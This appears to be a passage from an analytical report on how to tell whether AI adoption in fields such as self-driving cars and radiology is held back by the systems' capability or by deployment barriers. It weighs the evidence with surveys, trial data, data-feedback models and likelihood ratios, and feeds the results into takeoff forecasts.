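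Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told the site that the software adds work because he has to check its output for false positives and invented findings. As head of a practice, he would benefit from software that saved labour, so his complaint carries more weight than one from a radiologist who fears for her job. But it doesn't show whether he would check as much if he were not liable for what the software missed.

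*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on engineers. It is based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI agents in software development. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. At four of the 12, engineers had built experimental systems that went further than anything in daily use.

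The interviewees described four recurring barriers, and only one of them is plainly a limit of capability or of deployment.

| Barrier | Why it may be capability | Why it may be deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak results on the company's own code and languages | The model can't do the work | |
| Too much scattered information | The model loses track of long inputs | Nobody has connected the company's documents |
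| Varying output that nobody can certify | Unreliable results | Missing proof for a system that may be good enough |
| Confidential data | Local models are weaker | A rule keeps the stronger cloud model out |

In the last row, a rule causes a real weakness. An engineer at such a company would truthfully say that the AI isn't good enough, because the only model he may use can't do the work. An investigator could test whether the rule is the limit by running the stronger model on a similar task with no confidential data and seeing whether it succeeds.

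One company working under safety rules had built agents that break down possible malfunctions and rate their severity. It could not use them for safety work without documented limits on their behaviour, and it could not document those limits because the agents' output varied too much. To see which side of the third row applies, the company could run the same cases many times and count how often the rating changes. Large swings would show a capability limit. If the ratings stayed steady and correct, the missing certificate would be the obstacle.

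The researchers found all the companies through their professional networks, and these companies were keener on AI than most, so the study can't show how common each barrier is.

In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the McKinsey survey in the table above, about 20 percent of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The organisations that gained most from AI reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as the others. People rarely complain that they can't afford to use a tool more if it doesn't work, so this is good evidence that cost, a deployment limit, restricts those firms' use.

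In a commentary in the same report, a partner at McKinsey, which sells advice on organisational change, says that the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest, which supports the claim. But a company whose AI works well also has more reason to redesign its work, so the success could have led to the redesign.

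### Questions that separate the explanations

A survey can separate capability from deployment if respondents have used the system on the task in question and each question changes only one thing. An investigator could ask a radiologist who uses lung nodule software two questions:

- If the law allowed it and the maker paid for every mistake, would you let the software clear scans unchecked?
- If the software made half as many mistakes but the law and your liability stayed the same, would you let it do so?

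A "no" followed by a "yes" points to a capability limit, and a "yes" followed by a "no" points to a deployment limit. If she answers "no" to both, both limits may apply, or she may have an objection that neither question addresses, such as losing income.

For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2026), Ali, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 15 AI specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations and asked what each organisation would try first with unlimited resources. This question removes cost and staffing as obstacles, but not liability or doubts about accuracy.

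Ali and colleagues also separate organisations that lack the capacity to use AI from those that reject a use on principle and those that accept it on conditions, such as human oversight. If the system works, lack of capacity and rejection on principle are both deployment limits, but more money would overcome only the first. A demand for oversight could come from the system's errors or from a belief that a person should be accountable for the decision, so the interviewer should ask whether the organisation would drop the requirement after a year without a mistake.

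Questions about specific failures are harder to answer from general attitude. Instead of asking whether the software is accurate, an investigator could ask 40 radiologists for the last five cases in which each overruled it. Asking for the last five, rather than the worst, keeps one memorable mistake from dominating the answers. Experts who don't know which reading was the software's would then review the 200 cases. If the software was wrong in 150, the complaints describe real errors, though the investigator still needs the radiologists' error rate to know whether the software is worse. If the radiologists were wrong in 150, their distrust is itself a barrier to deployment.

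A list experiment can measure how common a motive is when people are too embarrassed to admit it. The investigator randomly splits the respondents into two groups and asks each person only how many reasons on a list apply to them. One group's list has four ordinary reasons for not using a product, and the other group's list adds a fifth, "it could reduce my income". If the first group averages 1.9 reasons and the second 2.3, about 40 percent of respondents hold the fifth reason, although nobody has said so individually.

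People who have never used the system on the task can only give an opinion. Their opinions can still help predict sales, because a hospital that believes a product is bad won't buy it even if the belief is wrong.

### Comparing answers with what people did next

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so researchers can compare their answers with later use. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the expected share was within 2 percentage points of the actual share on average. An error of that size is small now but would have been large in 2023, when only about 4 percent of firms used AI. According to TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected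 to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

Firms' reasons for adopting AI were a poorer guide. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the motives early adopters gave in a 2019 survey with later data on their industries. They found some links, notably with spending on research and development, but often no clear connection between a motive and the result it should have produced. The data cover whole industries, so individual firms may have got what they wanted. Still, a firm's statement that it will use AI seems to deserve more weight than its explanation of why.

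Forecasts with larger consequences were less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14 percent reported that it had. The gap also appeared among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it.

### How well driving and radiology experts have predicted

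McKinsey has surveyed leaders of the self-driving industry every two years since 2021. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reported that 60 percent named regulation as the greatest bottleneck. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* found about the same share in 2023, while the share naming technology had risen from 26 to 32 percent.

The years of supervised driving in Texas suggest that the majority was probably wrong about American trucks. Respondents in Europe were the most likely to blame regulation in 2021, and they may have been right about their own countries. Asking respondents about one type of vehicle in one place would have separated these cases.

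The experts' dates were also two to three years later in the 2023 survey than in the 2021 survey, so the technology had come no closer in two years. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* gives the dates from the next survey.

| Survey | Robotaxis at scale worldwide | Years away | Self-driving private cars and fully autonomous trucks | Years away |
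|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2029 | 6 | 2030 | 7 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 2032 | 7 |

If the forecast date for robotaxis keeps slipping by a year every two years, the five-year wait forecast in 2025 will take ten years, and robotaxis will reach that scale in 2035. The date for private cars and trucks is slipping by a year every year, so the same method gives no arrival date for them. Two surveys are thin evidence for a trend, and progress can come suddenly once a system meets the required standard, as Waymo's growth since 2024 suggests. Still, taking the industry's dates at face value ignores its record of postponing them.

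The forecasts that proved wrong were mostly too optimistic. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s, and it now projects that assisted driving will dominate new personal cars through 2035 and beyond. Ford also missed its 2021 target for driverless service, and Aurora missed its 2024 target.

Radiology has fewer forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. Hinton's ten years ran out in 2026 without his prediction coming true, but he is only one forecaster and was not a radiologist. Moriarity thinks medical AI today is closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are now. Radiologists have an interest in that view, and nobody can check it yet.

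## Allowing for capability that deployment itself builds

Moriarity's comparison of medical AI with the self-driving cars of 2010 doesn't explain how the cars got better. They improved partly because companies drove them on real roads and learned from their mistakes. When a system improves through use, a law that delays its use also delays its improvement. After some years the system is worse than it would have been, and an investigator who tests it will find a capability limit that a deployment barrier created.

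### The data feedback loop

The loop has five steps.

1. People use the system on real cases.
2. Their use leaves records, including records of the system's failures.
3. The records reach the developer, along with the right answers.
4. The developer retrains the system on them.
5. The better system wins more users or can work in more places, which produces more records.

If any step fails, use does nothing for capability. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how *D*, an AI company's stock of useful data, changes over time:

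d*D*/d*t* = *eQ* − *mD*

Here *Q* is the amount of use, *e* is the share of the logs that the company can turn into training data, and *m* is the rate at which old data go stale. The rule is assumed rather than estimated, but it shows why the amount of use can be a poor guide to how much useful data a company has. If a system handles 1,000 cases a year, 10 percent of them yield useful data, and a fifth of the stock goes stale each year, the stock levels off at 0.1 × 1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 500 cases, where gains match losses. A rival with a tenth of the use would have the same stock if it learned from every case and its data went stale at the same rate.

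### Two domains and one law

Suppose the systems in two domains both start at 50 points on some scale of capability, and research adds 2 points a year to each. A system needs 60 points before anyone can use it, and being in use adds another 4 points a year. The law forbids use in one domain but not in the other.

| Year | Free domain | Barred domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
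| 10 | 90 | 70 | 20 |

The free system goes into use in year 5 and then gains 6 points a year. Someone who tests both systems in year 10 will correctly find that the restricted one is 20 points weaker, but the law caused the entire gap (5 years × 4 points). The law had no effect in the first five years, when neither system was good enough to use. The investigator therefore needs to know both when a system reached the threshold and when the law took effect.

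Whether the barred domain is capability-limited in year 10 depends on the standard. If 60 points is enough for the specified task, the domain is deployment-limited. But suppose the system can be used under supervision from 60 points and can replace people only at 85. If the law were repealed in year 10, the system would replace nobody at first, but it would reach 85 points in two and a half years instead of seven and a half. An analyst who checked a year after repeal would find a system at 76 points and no replacement, and might wrongly conclude that the law had been harmless. Where deployment builds capability, comparisons before and after a rule change need to cover several years.

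The 20-point gap never closes in this model, because each year of use adds the same amount. In practice, learning often slows as experience accumulates. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models firms whose systems improve through use, and several of its results depend on how long the learning curve stays steep. If every doubling of experience adds the same number of points, a late starter gradually catches up. After repeal in year 10, the free system would have twice the barred system's years of use in year 15, but only 1.25 times as many in year 30. The gap that use created would shrink by about two-thirds between those two years.

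Tong and Manea also find that firms pooling their data initially deploy less than would be best for the group, because each ignores how its data would help its rival. The loop between deployment and capability can therefore run slowly even when no law restricts deployment.

### Tesla's miles and Waymo's

Mileage alone did not decide the outcome, because Waymo had a driverless service before Tesla despite driving far fewer miles. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence for European regulators, reports 6.5 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving. It is undated, but Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* cites 6.4 billion miles from Tesla's report of November 2025, so the total probably dates from around the end of that year. The Waymo figures for 2025 below are approximate.

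| Miles | Tesla, with a supervising driver | Waymo, with no driver | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total by about the end of 2025 | 6.5 billion | 170 million | 38 |
| During 2025 | nearly 2 billion | 120 million | 16 |
| During 2025, Tesla's highway miles left out | more than 700 million | 120 million | 6 |

Waymo was already running cars without drivers in Phoenix in 2020, while Tesla's customers still have to supervise. Tesla's advantage in data is smaller than its total mileage suggests, because nearly two-thirds of its 2025 miles were on highways. Koopman adds that owners probably use the software on easier stretches of road, and cites reports that it switches off in sun glare. When an owner takes over, the data also don't show what the software would have done next. A driverless car has to deal with the results of its own choices, so the developer may learn more from each mile, though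 nobody outside the two companies knows how much more.

Tesla argues that requiring a driver reflects how it divides responsibility, not what its technology can do. But it also writes that safety does not depend on flawless performance, partly because the driver can take over. That falls short of claiming the software could work alone.

The comparison is good evidence against the view that the company with the most miles wins. It is much weaker evidence about whether data matter at all, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps and service areas. For example, Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lasers and radar.

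Tesla's European tests suggest that deployment in one place can build capability for another. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and Tesla reports no collisions caused by the software. On fixed routes in six cities, the software passed 98.9 percent of roundabout tests and 99.2 percent of intersection tests. These results don't prove the software is safe, because engineers supervised the driving and Tesla chose what to report. But the software seems to have coped with European roads even though customers had used it almost entirely outside Europe. A ban damages capability only if it keeps the developer from collecting similar data in other places. California's truck ban did not stop Aurora from learning in Texas.

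### Scans and robots

Hospitals produce scans and radiologists' reports whether or not they use AI. A ban on the software therefore doesn't stop this data from accumulating, although privacy rules may keep it from the developer. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) similarly models a whole economy in which workers' output supplies the data that eventually trains their replacements. In radiology, using the software mainly adds knowledge of how it errs on new patients, and a silent trial can supply much of that.

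In medicine, the loop often breaks at the third step because the right answer arrives late and is kept in someone else's records. A biopsy may show weeks later whether a spot the program marked on a scan was cancer, but the software company usually cannot see the result. For screening, the developer would have to wait for interval cancers to appear, as the MASAI researchers did. The fourth step can also be slow, because an American company may need a new approval for a retrained model unless the FDA has authorised its plan for such changes in advance.

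Deploying a model can even corrupt the data used to train it later. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the record may show a false alarm. A model trained on that record would become less likely to raise the alert for the next such patient.

Deployment does little to improve radiology software, so barriers to use have probably held back its capability less than they would have held back a self-driving car's. If the software performs badly in a prospective trial, the investigator should not assume that legal barriers are the cause.

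Robots that handle objects are closer to driving, because records of grip, force and slippage come mostly from robots at work or from people operating them. Tong and Manea report that China had more than two million industrial robots by 2024, but a machine that repeats one programmed weld produces little data about handling unfamiliar objects. As a rough comparison, Tesla's nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 would take about 67 million hours at 30 mph. A robot working 16 hours a day would log 5,840 hours a year, so it would take about 11,000 robots to match those hours in one year. A new company with 100 robots would need more than a century.

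A shortage of robot data is still a poor clue to what caused the lag. Robots may have little data because safety rules kept them out of warehouses, or because they were too clumsy for anyone to want them.

### Measurements from search engines

Some of the best measurements of these loops come from search engines, which learn from the results users click on. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same searches using different amounts of its past user data, from 0.1 percent to all of it. People rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

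For popular searches, quality stopped improving at about 20 percent of the data, and Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare searches, which made up 74 percent of the traffic, quality was lower and still rising when Cliqz used all its data. If other fields behave the same way, a barrier to use will reduce performance only a little on ordinary cases but much more on rare ones, which are often the reason people are still needed.

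The gains may be small for a company that already has a lot of data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how results for new searches improve as data accumulate. They found that the relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that users click on from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work speculative because it needs strong assumptions.

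Hagiu and Wright (2021) conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that the advantage a company gains by learning from its customers' data is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect, in which a product becomes more useful simply because more people have it. However, *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) found in simulations that a small data advantage could grow into a large difference in market share. A company's large market share is therefore not proof that its system is much better.

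### General models and data from elsewhere

General models weaken the loop because they learn much of what they need from other fields. Farboodi and colleagues call this a spillover. In their model, if chains of spillovers link all tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, including tasks that start with hardly any data. Without spillovers, buyers may shift towards the cheap output of data-rich tasks, which then produce still more data, and people may keep the data-poor tasks indefinitely. A field can therefore lag for lack of data even if no law or person ever kept AI out of it.

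If research and spillovers add 5 points a year in the two-domain model and use of the system adds only 1, the barred system reaches 100 points in year 10 and the free one reaches 108. The gap falls from 20 points to 8, and both systems pass the 85 needed for replacement. The barred domain would then be deployment-limited, because only the law would be keeping its system out.

The quick gains that general models made on hard scans in late 2025 fit this pattern. Hospital use probably contributed little to these gains, because companies train such models mostly on other material. Some researchers doubt that general training will be enough for whole jobs, since much know-how never reaches the internet. Farboodi and colleagues describe one response, in which companies build simulated offices with an email inbox and a web browser and train AI in them. This training replaces some of the data that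 real use would have produced.

A better general model does not replace the buyer's experience. Tewari multiplies the quality of the AI by the firm's skill at using it, so a firm with half the skill gets half the value from the same model. If the law had kept a hospital from using AI for ten years, the hospital could buy the latest model on the day of repeal, but its staff would still have to learn how to select tasks and check results. Slow uptake after repeal may reflect this inexperience, a deployment limit, rather than a fault in the model. Tewari also assumes that a firm can build some of the skill through a pilot before it commits, so hospitals that ran pilots under the ban should adopt faster.

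### Separating the loop from other causes

The cleanest test of how much data from use improves a system is a sudden change in access to that data while the software and staff stay the same. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen at a small Chinese search engine that drew partly on the market leader's data. When the company cut off that source for some users, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. An AI developer could run a similar test by training one version of its system on all its data and another without the records from live use, then testing both on the same new cases. If the two versions perform about equally well, lost years of use cannot explain much of a lag.

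Another approach is to plot errors against total miles or cases, but the result can mislead because time passes as the miles add up. Suppose total miles double each year and errors halve each year. Errors might be falling because of the miles, or because engineers improve the software at that pace regardless, and the past data fit both explanations equally well. If a regulator stopped all use for two years, errors would not fall at all under the first explanation and would fall by three-quarters under the second.

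To separate the effect of miles from the effect of time, the investigator needs a period in which the two grow at different rates. Waymo may be entering one. Its total mileage more than tripled during 2025, but according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), it now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so the next doubling would take about 16 months. If crashes per mile keep falling as fast as before, the extra miles are probably not the main cause. The investigator should use the crash rate on each quarter's new miles, because the cumulative rate changes slowly.

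Comparing cities can also help. Waymo publishes its mileage and its reduction in injury crashes, relative to human drivers, for each of them.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% |

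Atlanta has less than a tenth of Phoenix's miles but a larger reduction. Local miles therefore seem to matter little, as one would expect if every car benefits from what the whole fleet has learned. The table doesn't show how strong this feedback loop is, because human crash rates differ widely between cities and the newer services started with later software. Local crash totals are even less useful. Infobae reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while crashes per mile fell.

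The investigator can also estimate how much it would have cost to collect the missing data. At 25 mph, paid test drivers would need 4 million hours to cover 100 million miles. At $30 an hour, their wages would come to $120 million, about 1 percent of what GM's Cruise lost in total. If the law allowed supervised testing and a rich company still didn't collect the data, the law is a poor explanation for its weak system. However, developers may learn less from supervised miles than from driverless ones, so paid testing may not replace all the missing data. The investigator can also look at simulation. If a developer improves its system quickly using only simulated cases, it needed the lost years of use less than it claims.

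### Which constraint came first

The constraint that first held a domain back need not be the one limiting it now. In the two-domain model, the law came first, but by year 10 the barred system also falls short of the 85 points needed to replace people. A forecast of next year's job changes should therefore treat the domain as capability-limited. An estimate of how fast AI improves without such barriers should not treat the slow years as typical, because the law caused part of the delay.

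A capability failure can also lead to a legal barrier that slows further learning. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits, which cut off the driverless miles Cruise had been learning from.

To find out whether the software was good enough before the law changed, the investigator can rerun archived versions on the same set of cases and see when the system first reached the level needed for use. If that was before the change, the law probably delayed the loop in which deployment builds capability. If it was afterwards, the law caused little delay.

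Even then, the law's share of the shortfall depends on how much the system improves through use. Suppose a system needs 95 points to replace people, and the barred system has 70 in year 10, which leaves it 25 short. If use adds 4 points a year, the system would have reached 90 without the law, so the law accounts for 20 of the missing 25 points. If use adds only 1 point a year, the system would have reached 75, and the law accounts for 5.

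## Combining the evidence and entering it in a takeoff forecast

The evidence about a lagging domain is usually mixed. A self-driving car may have an excellent crash record while a school district complains about it and insurers hesitate. The investigator has to weigh each finding, identify those that repeat one another, and turn the resulting diagnosis into numbers that a takeoff forecast can use.

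### Ranking the indicators

The table gives a likelihood ratio for a clear result from each indicator, in favour of whichever explanation the result supports. The ratios are judgements, and an investigator should adjust them to the case.

| Indicator | Ratio for a clear result | Usual error | Cost | Who can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long operating record with known mileage or caseload | 10 | Flatters the system | Very high, but the operator pays | The operator, who picks the places and supplies the mileage |
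| Silent or prospective trial of the system alone, judged by experts | 8 | Understates the system if data arrive badly | Moderate to high | Whoever selects the sites and cases |
| Places with looser rules | 6 for failure, 2 for success | Flatters the system | Low | Companies that choose easy places, and governments that subsidise them |
| Intervention rates | 5 if a fall survives every check, 1.3 if a company only announces it | Flatters the system | Low for the operator, often impossible for outsiders | The operator |
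| Tests on rare cases | 4 | Flatters the system | Moderate | The developer, who lists the case types |
| Unsanctioned use | 3 for tasks people hand over unchecked, about 1 for the whole job | Flatters the system | Low | Users who overrate or hide their use |
| Answers from practitioners, buyers and developers | 2 against the speaker's interest, 1.5 otherwise | Favours the speaker | Low | Respondents, and whoever words the questions |
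| Exits, insurance and investment | 1.4 for one exit, about 1 for a general AI exclusion | Follows markets and courts | Low | Owners, rivals and courts |
| Past-data benchmarks | 5 for a bad score, 1.5 for a good one | Flatters the system | Very low | The developer, through selected or leaked cases |

The operating record comes first because it covers the real task and, with enough events, its results are unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If chance were the only source of error, the likelihood ratio would be far above 10, but the 58 is an estimate and could be wrong. With few events the ratio stays close to 1, which is why the lack of proof about deaths over a billion miles had a ratio of only 0.87.

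Silent trials rank slightly lower because a technical fault can ruin a good model's score, as the image format did in Toronto. They deserve much less than 8 in driving, because the software never has to deal with its own mistakes during the trial. Evidence from places with looser rules deserves a 6 only when a system fails there, as driverless trucks did for years in Texas.

An intervention rate that passed every check would be valuable, but all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose theirs. Rare-case tests can expose a serious weakness hidden by a good average. For example, one model detected collapsed lungs mainly in patients whom doctors had already treated. These tests can't cover types of case that nobody thought to list.

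The remaining indicators are easy to collect but weak. Unsanctioned use shows which tasks people will hand over, such as the lawyer's first drafts, but gives no evidence about the work they keep. A single exit proves little, since GM closed Cruise while Waymo was expanding. Benchmarks come last because most published scores are good, and Epic's sepsis model shows that a good score on old records can mean little in practice.

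Six of the nine indicators usually overstate the system's capability. Anyone who combines the evidence without allowing for this will too often conclude that the technology works and that deployment is holding the domain back.

### Multiplying the ratios

Each finding multiplies the odds of a deployment limit:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃ …

Suppose three findings have ratios of 3, 2 and 0.5. If the findings are independent, their product of 3 turns even odds into a 75 percent probability of a deployment limit. But the second finding may just repeat the first, as when the first is a company's crash record and the second is a price cut that an insurer made after reading that record. The second ratio should then be 1, which lowers the product to 1.5 and the probability to 60 percent.

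The safest way to handle overlap is to judge each ratio given the findings already counted. The ratio for the lower price, for example, should be how much more probable that price is under one explanation than under the other, given the crash record. If that is hard to judge, a rough method is to raise the finding's original ratio to a power between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the finding that is new. If half of the second finding is new, its ratio of 2 becomes 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and the product is 2.1.

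Overlap matters most when there are many weak findings. Ten independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply to about 58, which turns even odds into a probability of 98 percent. If all ten came from one company's press releases, their combined ratio might be only 1.5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), identifies a similar problem with investment. The firms that spend most on AI often also publish the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other but aren't independent evidence.

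The investigator should also repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest ratios that seem defensible. If the answer switches between capability and deployment, the evidence has not settled the question.

### Urban robotaxis in late 2026

The task is to carry paying passengers without a driver on ordinary streets in a large American city that has little snow and no such service yet. The standard is the injury-crash rate of the city's human drivers, and the car's remote helpers count as part of the system. The investigator starts at even odds.

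| Finding | Ratio taken alone | Ratio after overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's serious crashes are far below the human rate on similar streets | 10 | 10 |
| Liability claims are also far below the human rate | 5 | 1.2 |
| Remote staff do at most about 6 percent of the labour of driving | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cars have passed school buses illegally, frozen in a power cut and entered flooded streets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
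| In Texas, where few rules apply, heavy rain still stops some cars | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product | 26 | 6.3 |

The claims come from the same cars on many of the same miles, so they add little to the crash record. Counting them in full would give a 96 percent probability of a deployment limit, and allowing for the overlap gives 86 percent. The failures with buses and floods lower the figure because they happened on ordinary streets and no rule caused them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the school-bus failures led to a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, and that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets.

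Cost may hold Waymo back as well as permission. Nearly half of its miles in California last summer carried no rider, so the service may cost more than a taxi with a driver. A forecaster should record cost separately, because engineering and better fleet management could lower it without any change in the law. The diagnosis applies only to the best system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

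The answer reverses if the task includes freeways. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped using freeways, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles and returned to them in late July with new software. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone on US 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

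California's ban on Waymo's freeway service points more to a capability limit than a deployment limit, because it followed a failure that a recall and a software update had not fixed. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, reported that Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets, where no ban applied. Suppose the repeated failure has a ratio of 0.2 and the wider suspension has a ratio of 0.7, since Waymo may have acted partly to protect its reputation. Starting from even odds, the probability of a deployment limit is then 12 percent. Waymo points out that the construction-zone incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and there is no published rate at which people drive into closed lanes. If people did so as often as Waymo's cars, the ratio for the repeated failure would be closer to 1.

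The conclusion depends on the date as much as on the type of road. In October 2022, an investigator studying city streets would have had no large body of crash data, and Argo's closure alone would have left the odds between a capability limit and a deployment limit close to even.

The most useful new fact would be the crash rate in Waymo's newer cities. Waymo now operates in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but its published comparison covers only five areas. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo would have about 7 at its usual rate. If the rate in the newer cities matched the human rate, a likelihood ratio of 0.1 would cut the 86 percent to 39 percent.

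### Radiologists' reading in late 2026

The task is to report every adult CT scan and X-ray in a general American hospital as accurately as a typical radiologist, without a radiologist's review. Any working software counts, authorised or not, so a missing authorisation is treated as a barrier to deployment.

| Finding | Ratio taken alone | Ratio after overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Most products look for one condition, and few cover whole regions of the body | 0.4 | 0.4 |
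| Software that may work alone in Europe cleared only 7.8 percent of a set of Danish chest X-rays | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| General models are overconfident on hard scans | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A company's whole-scan models made no more serious errors than radiologists on past scans | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| An AI specialist says detection tools can slow radiologists down | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The probability of a deployment limit is 14 percent after allowing for overlap. The first two findings overlap because companies seek approval one condition at a time, which keeps products narrow in both America and Europe. The specialist, Curtis Langlotz, directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging. He told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is true or false. His remark goes against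 his interest, but it concerns tools that assist a doctor, so it is weak evidence about software working alone.

The whole-scan models are the best evidence on the other side. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports a study of 237,905 past American exams that radiologists had read without AI. The company compared the models' findings for 50 conditions with the original reports. Radiologists who didn't know the source of each finding then judged a large random subset of the exams with a finding from the model, the original report or both. For every condition, the models added confirmed findings to those in the original reports, about 40 percent more on average.

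That figure doesn't show that the software could work alone, because the software may be like the program that finds cancers a doctor missed but misses others the doctor caught. The error rates are more relevant, but the company calls them preliminary. The review also left out exams in which neither the model nor the radiologist had noticed anything, so it would miss any problems that both overlooked. For now, radiologists edit and sign every report.

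Regulation doesn't yet explain why American hospitals lack such software, because nobody has submitted a product to the FDA. Sectra (2026), an imaging company, announced in November that it would demonstrate autonomous chest X-ray analysis at a trade show and was still planning to seek FDA clearance for selected applications. The expected cost of a submission may, however, have put companies off.

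The answer is the opposite for a narrower task, the second reading of most mammograms in a European programme where two radiologists now read each one. The MASAI trial found AI-supported reading no worse by its preset margin, which gives a likelihood ratio of perhaps 5 in favour of a deployment limit. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist. If the certificate adds a ratio of 1.5, the probability of a deployment limit rises from even odds to 88 percent. Adoption still has to follow national guidelines.

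Vara's certificate lets the software close a case alone, which goes further than the second reading and has less evidence behind it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's main study tested a different way of using the software. Vara's safety system returns a clinic to full human reading when its performance signals drift outside set limits, and a forecaster would want to know how often that happens.

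The answer for the whole hospital could also change with the date. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, reports that training a general model on 150,000 of its own chest X-ray exams raised the share of lung nodules the model found from 62.6 to 80.8 percent, with a modest loss of specificity. Cutting misses by about half suggests that part of the present shortfall comes from a lack of local data, which hospitals could supply by working with developers.

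A silent trial would be the most informative new evidence if it covered every scan in an ordinary hospital and experts also checked a sample of the scans that both the software and the radiologists had called normal. If the software did no worse than the radiologists, a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the probability from 14 to 56 percent.

### Crossing time and delay

A diagnosis gives a takeoff forecaster two quantities. The crossing time is the number of years a system takes to get from the bottom of the human range to a skilled person's standard, and the delay is the time from reaching that standard to wide use. The same total can be split between the two in very different ways, as in driving.

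The diagnosis above suggests that self-driving cars became capable enough sometime between the first driverless service in 2020 and the strong crash record of 2024. In about 2014, Waymo's team, then part of Google, gave Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software, a ride around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect. A forecaster who dates the ability to that ride will conclude that law and habit have held the cars back ever since. The table uses 2022 as the date the ability arrived and the 2005 desert race as a rough starting point. Its last two columns apply each history to a hypothetical field that enters the human range in 2027.

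| Reading of driving's history | Crossing time | Delay so far | New field with no barriers: wide use | New field with the same barriers: wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able since 2014, then held back | 9 years | 12 years | 2036 | 2048 |
| Able since about 2022 | 17 years | 4 years | 2044 | 2048 |

Both readings give the same date for a field with barriers like driving's, so the mistake is easy to miss there. In fields with few barriers, the wrong reading puts wide use eight years too early. AI research is the most important of these fields for takeoff. Driving's crossing time doesn't apply directly to AI research, where mistakes usually do less harm, but any forecast that used driving as a guide would carry over the error.

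A forecaster who mistakes a capability limit for a deployment limit will also expect use to jump when a law changes, and will take the absence of a jump as a sign that some other barrier remains. The opposite mistake makes AI progress look slower than it is. Suppose software could do the second reading of mammograms in 2021 and programmes adopt it in 2027. Someone who takes 2027 as the crossing date will place the crossing six years too late, and will be surprised by how quickly similar software takes over work that needs no permission.

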